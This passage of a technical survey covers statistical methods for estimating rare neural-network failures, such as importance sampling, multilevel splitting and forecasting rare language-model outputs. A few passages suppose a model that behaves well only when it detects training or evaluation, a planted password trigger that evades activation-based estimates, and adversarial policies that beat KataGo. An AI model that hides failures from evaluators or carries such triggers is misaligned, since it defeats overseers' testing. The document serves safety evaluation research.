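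2. Train the failure predictor to estimate the chance of failure from the other recorded facts.
3. Draw 1,000 random starting conditions for a driving agent, or 10,000 for a humanoid, and run the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
4. Repeat with new starting conditions until the agent fails.

The savings were very large:

| Median result | Driving | Humanoid |
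|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| The same with the predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The researchers also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. Finding a failure this way took about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid. The method found no failures for one humanoid, because the agent had learned to handle those starts but could still fall from others.

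### Importance sampling

Testing only the most dangerous starting conditions finds failures quickly but gives little information about how common they are. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws inputs from a distribution Q that favours inputs likely to cause failures, then weights each observed failure by D(x)/Q(x), the input's probability in normal use divided by its probability under Q.

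Uesato and colleagues drew starts from D and accepted each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. A start with a 1% predicted chance of failure had a 10% chance of being accepted. Using the square root minimizes the variance of the estimated failure rate when the same start sometimes leads to failure and sometimes doesn't. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of 3 with 95% confidence, this method needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a failure, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails, while a search can stop at the first failure.

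The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, provided that every start that can fail has some chance of acceptance, but nearly every individual estimate may still be wrong. Suppose a tester knows of a region that contains one in 10,000 draws from D, and the network fails on 1% of those draws. The region then adds 10⁻⁶ to the overall failure probability. By testing only there, the tester can measure that contribution to within 10% in about 10,000 tests, instead of the 100 million needed when sampling from all of D.

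Suppose the network also fails in another region that the tester doesn't know about, with a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶. As a precaution, the tester draws one test in 100 from the whole of D. If each run has 10,000 tests, only about one run in 1,100 will hit the unknown region. That single failure has a weight of 100, so the estimated failure probability from that run will be 1%, which is 1,000 times too high. The estimate from every other run will be about 10⁻⁶, which is about 10 times too low. The average over all runs is the true probability, 10⁻⁵.

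Uesato and colleagues could rule out a large error of this kind because they also ran up to 20 million random episodes per agent. Nobody could run enough episodes to do the same for a much rarer failure. Their method also assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same ways as its weaker versions. That is plausible for a humanoid that gradually learns to balance, but less so for a failure that appears late in training or a trojan that somebody plants afterwards, because the predictor would have no examples of either.

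Better estimates also help a developer choose which network to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different times in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the tester could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the researchers could select a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

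### Splitting a rare event into common ones

A tester without training records can often still measure how close the network came to failing. For a classifier, a natural failure score is minus the margin (the right category's lead over the best wrong one), so it is negative for a correct answer and reaches zero at a failure. Adaptive multilevel splitting uses this score to approach the failures in stages:

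1. Draw N random inputs from D and calculate their scores.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of them reach. An input from D reaches this level with a probability of about 0.1.
3. Discard the inputs below the level, and copy the others until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, refusing any step that would take it below the level. Other refusals keep the copies distributed as D would distribute them above the level.
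5. Set a higher level in the same way and repeat until the level reaches zero. Multiply the fractions from all the stages to get the failure probability.

In the ideal case, every stage has 1,000 independent samples. Each stage's estimate of its 0.1 probability then has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, by the earlier formula. A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six stages, whose squared errors add up to about 0.054, so the final relative error is about 23%. The six stages use 6,000 samples in total. Plain sampling would need about 18 million for the same accuracy, 3,000 times as many.

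Real savings are smaller because the copies start out identical and need many steps to become nearly independent. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps per stage. Each step takes a forward pass for each copy, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about 50 million passes. Plain sampling would need 185 million passes to match the ideal accuracy of 10,000 copies, so the method saves less than a factor of 4. The saving is much larger for rarer failures, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 800,000 at 10⁻¹².

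Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already checked 500 properties of this network and found that 172 had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172, usually in about 3 seconds. Plain sampling ran for about 3 minutes and 10¹⁰ samples per property, and found no counterexample for 8 of them. Those 8 probably have failure probabilities below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

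The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million weights, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, compared with an hour for plain sampling. The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. Webb and colleagues also trained a smaller digit classifier to resist pixel changes of up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and tracked its failure probability during training. Failures also became rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 they began to grow more common again after about 20 passes through the training data. Checking only whether a counterexample existed would not have revealed this trend.

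If the network has no failures, splitting never reaches level zero and would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running estimate of the failure probability drops below a chosen minimum (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment) and report zero, which does not prove that no failure exists.

### Using gradients to reach the failures

Random steps work badly when the input has thousands of dimensions, because few steps bring the copy closer to failure. A white-box tester can compute the gradient of the failure score and use it to propose steps that raise the score. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) does this in a method similar to splitting. It replaces the hard levels with a smooth preference for high scores that grows stronger at each stage, so that gradients can guide the steps.

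They added random noise to single pictures and estimated how often the noise would make a network misclassify them. For one handwritten digit, a very long run of their method gave a probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Their method came close to this with 5 or 10 rounds of moves per stage, while Webb and colleagues' splitting needed at least 500. With fewer rounds, splitting gave estimates that were far too low, which makes a network look safer than it is.

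The difference was even greater on larger networks. The failure probability was about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ for a picture given to MobileNetV2, a classifier with 3.4 million weights, and about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ for another picture given to ResNet18, which has 11 million weights. Splitting returned zero for the ResNet18 picture even with large settings, and plain sampling would need about 270 million passes to find one failure on it.

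The true probabilities are unknown, so Tit and colleagues used long runs of their own method as the reference. On the digits, the other methods converged to the same value given enough steps, which is reassuring, but they all search in a similar way and could miss the same failures. Each number describes noise around a single picture. Tit and colleagues point out that the failure rate over a whole test set is usually much higher, because it comes mainly from a few fragile pictures, and plain sampling can measure it.

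Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues had earlier combined gradients with a learned change of coordinates in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020). At each stage, their method trains a network to map the current samples onto a simple bell-shaped distribution, which makes it easier to move the samples and to compare the distributions of successive stages. According to their analysis, the computation needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of log p, where p is the failure probability, while for plain sampling it grows with 1/p. If the samples spread properly at every stage, a failure probability of 10⁻¹² would take 4 times as much computation as one of 10⁻⁶, rather than a million times as much.

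Every method in their comparison had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs per estimate. The table gives the typical relative error over ten trials, calculated from the squared errors that they report:

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial two-input problem | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
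| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The errors for the racing agents include only the variation between trials, because even 2 million random runs were too few to measure their true failure rates precisely. The two agents had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but one failed about 2.6 times as often as the other. A developer who compared only average reward would have had no reason to prefer either agent.

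In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. Other researchers had proved that the controller succeeds from every starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which the proof doesn't cover, and the controller failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failures lie in a thin, irregular region of inputs, and splitting moved its samples so poorly there that it did worse than plain sampling.

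### Failures with no warning around them

Splitting and the gradient methods start from ordinary random inputs and move in small steps towards higher scores, which works if the score rises gradually on the way to a failure. A signal that only records whether the agent crashed gives them no gradual rise to follow, so Uesato and colleagues did not use splitting.

Suppose a network has two failure regions. The first has a probability of 10⁻¹² and lies at the top of a long, gentle rise in the score. The second has a probability of 10⁻⁹, but the score just outside it is as low as anywhere else. With Webb and colleagues' settings, a splitting run that reaches the first region takes about 110 million passes. Even if every pass used a fresh random input, the run would have only about a 10% chance of hitting the second. Most runs would therefore report 10⁻¹², which is 1,000 times too low. Because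 these runs would agree with one another, repeating the run would only make the tester more confident in the wrong estimate.

Gradients don't help here, because outside the isolated region they contain no information about it. Neural bridge sampling has the same weakness, since it fits its change of coordinates to the samples it already has. Plain sampling avoids this problem, but would need 3 billion tests for a 95% chance of finding the region.

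It is unclear how often ordinary training produces isolated failures. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 violated properties of the collision network, which suggests that isolated failures weren't a problem there, but that network has only six inputs. People can create isolated failures on purpose, as the planted trojans and the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench show.

### Finding a failure without knowing its frequency

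An adversarial search looks for any input that makes the network fail, without estimating how often such inputs occur, and it is often very fast. Suppose a classifier has 784 inputs, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and fails when the input lies more than 4.75 from the centre in one particular direction. A random input typically lies about 28 from the centre, but only about 1 along that direction, so random testing finds a failure about once in a million tests. The gradient points exactly in that direction, so a search can find a failure in a single step.

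The failing input alone isn't enough to calculate the one-in-a-million figure. The search would return the same input whether failures filled the whole space beyond that point, as they do here, or only a thin sliver of it. Tit and colleagues make the same objection to using attacks to measure reliability.

The best-known example comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained networks specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

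The 97% is KataGo's failure rate against an opponent looking for this weakness. It doesn't measure how often KataGo makes the same blunder in ordinary games, where the positions that cause it may be extremely rare.

Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained against their attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on losing positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some protected the program against known attacks, but none withstood adversaries newly trained to beat the defended version.

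This happened in a setting that favours the defender. Go is a narrow task, the programs are extremely strong on average, and the rules determine who won, so there is no test oracle problem. A developer who had checked the repairs by replaying the old attacks would have concluded that some of the repairs worked. Most of the new attacks that won reliably were again "cyclic", exploiting the program's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a ring. The extra training had evidently taught the programs to handle particular versions of the trick without correcting the underlying misjudgement.

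## Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model that fails on one query in ten million has a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 tests, but should fail about 100 times in a billion uses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that rate, ChatGPT reaches a billion uses in less than half a day. Random testing would need about 30 million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing this failure at least once.

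A distribution shift can make a rare failure far more common. Suppose a model always fails on an odd type of prompt that makes up one in ten million test queries. If somebody posts the trick online and the prompt's share rises to one in 10,000, the failure becomes 1,000 times as frequent, even though the weights haven't changed. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also worry about a model that looks for clues that it is still in training and behaves well only when it finds them. They suggest testing such a model on a distribution broad enough to give every input it might receive in use at least a tiny probability. The probability of failure on that distribution could be extremely small, so the tester would need a way to measure it.

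Most methods in the previous section move an input towards a failure in small steps. This is hard with text because a tester can only replace whole tokens, and a single replacement may change the meaning completely.

### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton compared estimation methods on three small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each model takes a text of 21 to 34 tokens, computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and outputs the token with the highest logit. The same text always produces the same output, so only the input is random. The task is to estimate the share of random texts for which the model outputs a chosen target token.

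Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code, and English and Spanish words. Tokens are drawn independently, so the texts are jumbled but have realistic word frequencies. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random texts per distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and limited each method to 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. With that many calls, a token of probability 10⁻⁷ has a 0.7% chance of appearing at least once under plain sampling.

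Two of their methods use importance sampling. The simpler one, called ITGIS, changes how often each token appears at each position:

1. Draw a batch of texts, at first from the normal distribution.
2. Compute the gradient of the target token's logit with respect to the input. For every position and every token in the vocabulary, this estimates how much the logit would rise if that token stood there.
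3. Average these estimates into a score s, and multiply the token's normal probability by e^(s/T), where the constant T controls how strong the preference is. If s/T is 3, the token becomes about 20 times as likely, before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Draw the next batch from the new distribution. Weight each text that produces the target to correct for the change, and repeat. The final estimate is the average over all batches.

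ITGIS treats each position separately, so it can't account for cases where the target has the highest logit only when, say, the last two tokens are the same. The other method, MHIS, takes a random walk through whole texts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule that makes the walk favour texts with a high target logit.

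### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Both of these methods return zero unless they find a text that produces the target. Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, can give a nonzero estimate without finding one. It records the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on ordinary texts and estimates how often they would reach values that make the network output the target.

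The crudest version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. If the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, it must be five standard deviations above its mean for the target to have the highest logit. The probability of that is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Wu and Hilton used a slightly adjusted formula and called the method Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD).

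Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses more of the network:

1. Run the model on n random texts and store the last internal vector for each, a list of 512 numbers from which the model computes all its logits.
2. Rescale these vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and their components are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest rescaled vector that makes the target win. Split every stored vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
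4. Combine every a with every b, including those from different texts, and calculate the share of the n² combinations in which the target wins. Sorting the a parts makes this possible without checking each pair.

Suppose the target wins only if a and b both take unusual values, each of which occurs in one of every 10,000 texts. If a and b are independent, the target's probability is 10⁻⁸. Among 65,536 texts, about 6.6 have the right a and 6.6 the right b, but almost certainly none has both. Pairing every a with every b gives about 43 winning pairs out of 4.3 billion, which is 10⁻⁸. If a and b are not independent, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, the two unusual values might never occur together, so the true probability would be zero. The rescaling removes correlation between a and b, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially at their extremes.

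### How the methods ranked

For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 0 for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which many methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted all the estimates with the formula ax^c + b, fitting its three constants to the true probabilities of the other tokens.

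After this adjustment, both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat GLD. GLD barely beat using the best single constant as the estimate for every token, which is about what plain sampling could achieve. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The ranking also depended on the inputs, with MHIS doing well on hexadecimal text, for instance, and ITGIS on Spanish.

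Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the adjustment requires knowing the true probabilities, which a developer with a real model doesn't have. The original ranking therefore applies to corrected estimates that nobody could produce in practice. Parulekar and Liu found that the raw importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens.

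### Should an estimate depend on finding a failure?

ARC, where Wu and Hilton did this work, still prefers activation extrapolation, even though importance sampling performed better, because it argues that some failures may be impossible to find. For example, a model could output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit value that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input with one particular hash is infeasible, so the estimate from importance sampling would be zero. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ without having to find such an input.

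ARC also wants to use the estimates in training, by adjusting the weights to lower the estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which developers already do by finding failing inputs and training on them. An estimate from activations could guide training even when nobody has found a failing input.

The hash example also shows how an estimate can fail. Suppose somebody alters the model to output the forbidden hash whenever the input is a secret 20-letter password. A random string of 20 letters matches the password with probability 5 × 10⁻²⁹, which is more than 10⁴⁸ times 2⁻²⁵⁶. The model's activations on ordinary inputs could stay the same, so an estimate extrapolated from them wouldn't change. The same weakness affects the case that ARC cares about most, a model that behaves well until it detects that it is in use. An estimator would have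 to account for the part of the network that detects this.

If importance sampling finds a failing input, anyone can rerun it, whereas extrapolation gives only an estimated probability, such as 10⁻¹². If developers train a model to lower the estimate, they may only teach it to break the estimator's assumptions. I think the hash argument shows that searching for failing inputs isn't always enough, but it doesn't show that any existing alternative is reliable.

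The benchmark is also very different from the failures people fear. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that real prompts don't consist of independent tokens, and that a simple filter could block a single unwanted token. Harmful behaviour probably involves long answers or sequences of actions.

### Splitting inside the network

On the same benchmark, Parulekar and Liu tested a new method that applies the previous section's splitting technique to the network's last internal vector instead of the text. They first fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the vectors that ordinary texts produce. The failure score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The gradient of the fitted distribution guides the small steps so that the vectors stay plausible.

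They also proposed a family of penalties that stay finite when an estimate is zero. A parameter α sets how much more heavily underestimates are penalized than overestimates. At α = 1.5, the two penalties are about equal. At α = 2, the penalty is nearly the same as Wu and Hilton's, so a tenfold underestimate is penalized almost five times as much as a tenfold overestimate.

The best method depended on α. When α was 1.5, the new method beat all the older ones on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. When α was 2, QLD beat the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. A developer who wants conservative warnings might therefore choose QLD, but its overestimates were worst for the rarest tokens, where a false alarm could be very large.

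Even the measured probabilities used as ground truth are imprecise for tokens this rare. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 4.3 billion texts, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. This is small compared with the methods' own errors, which varied from token to token by between 0.6 and 3.1 orders of magnitude. As with QLD, some of the internal vectors the new method uses may not correspond to any possible text, and no amount of sampling will reveal which ones.

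### Rare answers to a single prompt

Deployed models usually choose their tokens at random, so a fixed prompt can have rare answers too. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, study these answers with methods physicists developed to study rare changes in molecules. They use TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million weights that writes simple children's stories. They ask how often it writes text that is very hard to read, as measured by a standard readability index, and how often it writes text that is extremely probable or improbable under the model.

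The method multiplies the normal probability of each story by e^(−λφ), where φ is the story's readability score and λ sets the strength and direction of the bias. Suppose ordinary stories score 5 and one in a million scores 25. With λ = −0.7, the hard-to-read stories become about 1.2 million times more likely relative to the ordinary ones and make up just over half the new distribution. To sample from this distribution, the program cuts a story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. Repeating this produces a long chain of related stories.

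Recovering the normal probabilities also requires the constant that makes each biased distribution add up to 1, which nobody can calculate directly. Dorman and colleagues run chains at several values of λ whose distributions overlap, then solve for all the constants together. They could also generate millions of ordinary stories, enough to measure behaviour close to typical. Estimates of rarer behaviour depend on the biased chains, so they calculate confidence intervals by resampling the data.

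Liu and colleagues avoid biased distributions altogether. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, always lets the original model choose the next tokens, but spends more of the budget on answers that seem to be heading for a failure:

1. Start N answers to the same prompt, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every answer by a few tokens.
3. Group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. Copy answers in small groups and drop some from large ones, so that each group gets about the same number, while keeping each group's total weight unchanged.
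4. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

For example, 990 of 1,000 answers might be in an ordinary group and 10 in a suspicious one. After step 3, each group has 500. Each ordinary answer now has a weight of 0.00198 and each suspicious one 0.00002, so a failure among the suspicious copies adds very little to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, but poor groups make it vary more. Clustering the model's internal numbers gave the best signal early in an answer, while the score from the toxicity classifier that also defined failure was better later on.

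The main test used TinyStories-33M and one story prompt. Liu and colleagues generated 1,048,576 ordinary stories and measured a toxicity rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. They then ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples. The gain in the table is the number of samples plain sampling would need for the same precision, divided by the number the method used. Liu and colleagues give no gain for the two rival methods, Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk, which learn to steer the model towards failures. The table's gains for these two were calculated by applying the same formula to the reported spread, and the row for plain sampling was also calculated.

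| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs returning zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, classifier score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% | 0.2 |
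| Twisted SMC | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13% | 0.5 |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 11% | 0.6 |

The best grouping only halves the number of samples needed, and the error in a single run is still typically larger than the probability being estimated. The reference rate used as the true probability comes from just 13 toxic stories, so it has a standard error of about 28%. Liu and colleagues report relative errors as low as 1%, but the reference rate is too imprecise for these to show that one good method is better than another.

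They also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on requests that the models should refuse. For Llama, they used 10,000 ordinary answers to estimate the failure rates in three categories at 0.25%, 2.6% and 3.8%, so these failures were not very rare. With 1,024 samples per run, weighted ensemble sampling came closer to these rates than the two competing methods. But in the two more common categories, its estimates varied between runs by 0.52 and 0.76 percentage points, compared with about 0.50 and 0.60 expected from plain sampling of 1,024 answers. In the rarest category it varied less than plain sampling would, although five runs are too few to say by how much.

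### Forecasting from a small evaluation

A developer may care more about the worst query among billions than about the average failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small evaluation to forecast how risky that worst query will be. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives the unwanted answer to that query. When tried once, a query that fails once in 1,000 attempts usually looks as safe as one that fails once in a billion, but its elicitation probability is a million times higher.

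They forecast Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation. They plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, fit a straight line, and extend it to larger n. The line implies that −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold. For instance, if Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a third each time, so the forecast is about 0.002 for Q(10,000) and about 0.065 for Q(1,000,000).

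Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a line like this. The forecast also assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the top ten scores are far enough into the tail to show its shape.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the real maximum. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were within one order of magnitude of the real maximum 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.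 The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

The results were better for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the average error was 0.05 in the probability itself. In another test, on a smaller set of realistic full answers, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

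Many low-risk queries can add up to a serious risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 10⁻⁵ probability of eliciting an unwanted output, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The researchers extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because they had to run the larger set of queries to check the result. They expect the method to carry over to billions of queries. Starting from an evaluation of 1,000 queries, that would mean extending the line over six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

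### When forecasts run low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026; earlier titled *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*) explains where the forecast errors come from. Random variation in the top few scores usually makes the forecast too high, because the standard way of plotting these scores makes the line slightly too steep. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low, and it is too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line at the extremes. The forecast is also too low if deployment includes a rare, dangerous type of query that the evaluation happened to miss.

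Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

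A better forecasting formula can't solve this if the common queries contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that the existing formula works:

1. Split a large set of training queries at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment.
2. Forecast the deployment's highest scores from the evaluation set, and compare them with the actual scores.
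3. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error, but block any part of the adjustment that would work by raising a query's risk.
4. Add a penalty for changing the model's ordinary behaviour, and repeat with new splits.

The block in step 3 matters because a model can also become predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without the block and with a single fixed split, the squared error on new tasks fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

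The main test was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, must not reveal a password. Optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation of 44 prompts would contain none about 87% of the time. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold, while ordinary safety training and a correction to the forecast each reduced it less than 6-fold. The training also cut the highest probability of a leak by roughly 40 orders of magnitude, about as much as ordinary safety training did. In a navigation game with rare traps, the error fell 14-fold, no better than the 15-fold reduction from training the agent to do well.

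A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In earlier runs on these prompts, the main method had ruined the model's replies because the penalty for changing ordinary behaviour applied at the wrong token.

All of this requires deployment-sized sets of queries for training, and the new tasks were always of the same types as the training tasks. If nobody has thought of a type of failure, the simulated deployment probably won't contain it, so the forecast can miss it. Training against a score can also teach the model to fail in ways the score doesn't measure, such as revealing the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in models with 4 billion weights. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the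 trained model leaked it in none.

### Who decides that an output is a failure

Wu and Hilton's benchmark has a perfect test oracle, since whether a token has the highest logit can be checked exactly. Studies of more realistic failures have to use a substitute. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which misses the same information worded differently. In their more realistic test, an answer counted as useful if it contained a certain keyword, even if the rest was wrong. Liu and colleagues used classifiers, and the toxicity rate depended heavily on where they set the threshold. For one story prompt, lowering it from 5 to 3 raised the measured rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Weighted ensemble sampling could still reuse its old stories to estimate the rate at the new threshold, with errors of 1% to 14%, whereas the two competing methods gave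 estimates about 60% too low.

When failures are very rare, false alarms distort the estimated failure rate much more than missed failures do. Suppose a model fails once in ten million answers, and a classifier catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers. A billion answers would contain about 100 failures. The classifier would flag about 90 of them, along with about a million harmless answers, so the measured failure rate would be about 0.1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Without the false alarms, missing the other 10 failures would make the estimate only 10% too low.

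If people reviewed a random 1,000 of the flagged answers, they would most likely find no real failure. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't work either, because the tester would need about 100 billion correctly labelled answers to know the false-alarm rate to within 10⁻⁷, the size of the failure rate itself. A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

More efficient sampling doesn't remove the problem, because these methods search for whatever the classifier flags, including false alarms. They would estimate the 0.1% precisely, but a few thousand ordinarily sampled answers could already estimate it roughly. For half of the flagged answers to be real failures, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 9 × 10⁻⁸. Confirming that would require testing the classifier on about 33 million harmless answers with no false alarms.

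Wu and Hilton point out that another model can act as the judge, for example by reading a program and answering whether it contains bugs. This makes the event precise enough to estimate, but the result is only the probability that the judge answers yes. For catastrophes, they recommend a definition so strict that a model could never meet it by accident. That would eliminate most false alarms, but it would also miss any serious failure that doesn't fit the definition.

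## Where mathematical models differ from running networks

A developer can't tell that a number inside a program is wrong without knowing what it should be. Theory can sometimes supply the expected value, as it does for the starting loss of an untrained classifier. That prediction needs hardly any assumptions, but theorems about training usually need many more, such as infinitely wide layers, infinitely small steps or exact arithmetic. When a running network departs from what one of these theorems predicts, the code may be faulty, or it may be correct and the theorem may not apply to that network. The developer has to find out which before changing anything.

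### Infinitely wide networks

Training is hard to analyse because the output depends on the weights in a complicated way. But if the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, a linear formula is a good approximation:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f lists how fast the output for input x changes as each weight changes. The formula is linear in the weights but can be a complicated function of x.

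The weights in a very wide layer can stay close to where they started. Suppose a layer has n neurons, with starting weights of about 1, and the network adds up the neurons' outputs and divides by √n. If training moves each weight by about 1/√n in a useful direction, each neuron changes the output by about 1/n, and the n changes add up to about 1. With 10,000 neurons, each weight has to move by only about 0.01.

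Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, turned this into a theorem. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ) · ∇f(x′, θ)

and it measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. They proved that as the layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, K approaches a fixed formula and stays constant throughout training. The proof assumes random starting weights, the division by √n, a smooth activation function and infinitely small steps. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) adds unlimited training time to the list.

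With a constant K and squared error, the errors r on the training examples follow dr/dt = −Kr. For two training examples, with K equal to 2 for each example with itself and 1 between them, the average of the two errors shrinks as e^(−3t) and their difference as e^(−t). At t = 1, about 5% of the average and 37% of the difference remain. A developer could predict the whole training curve this way without training the network.

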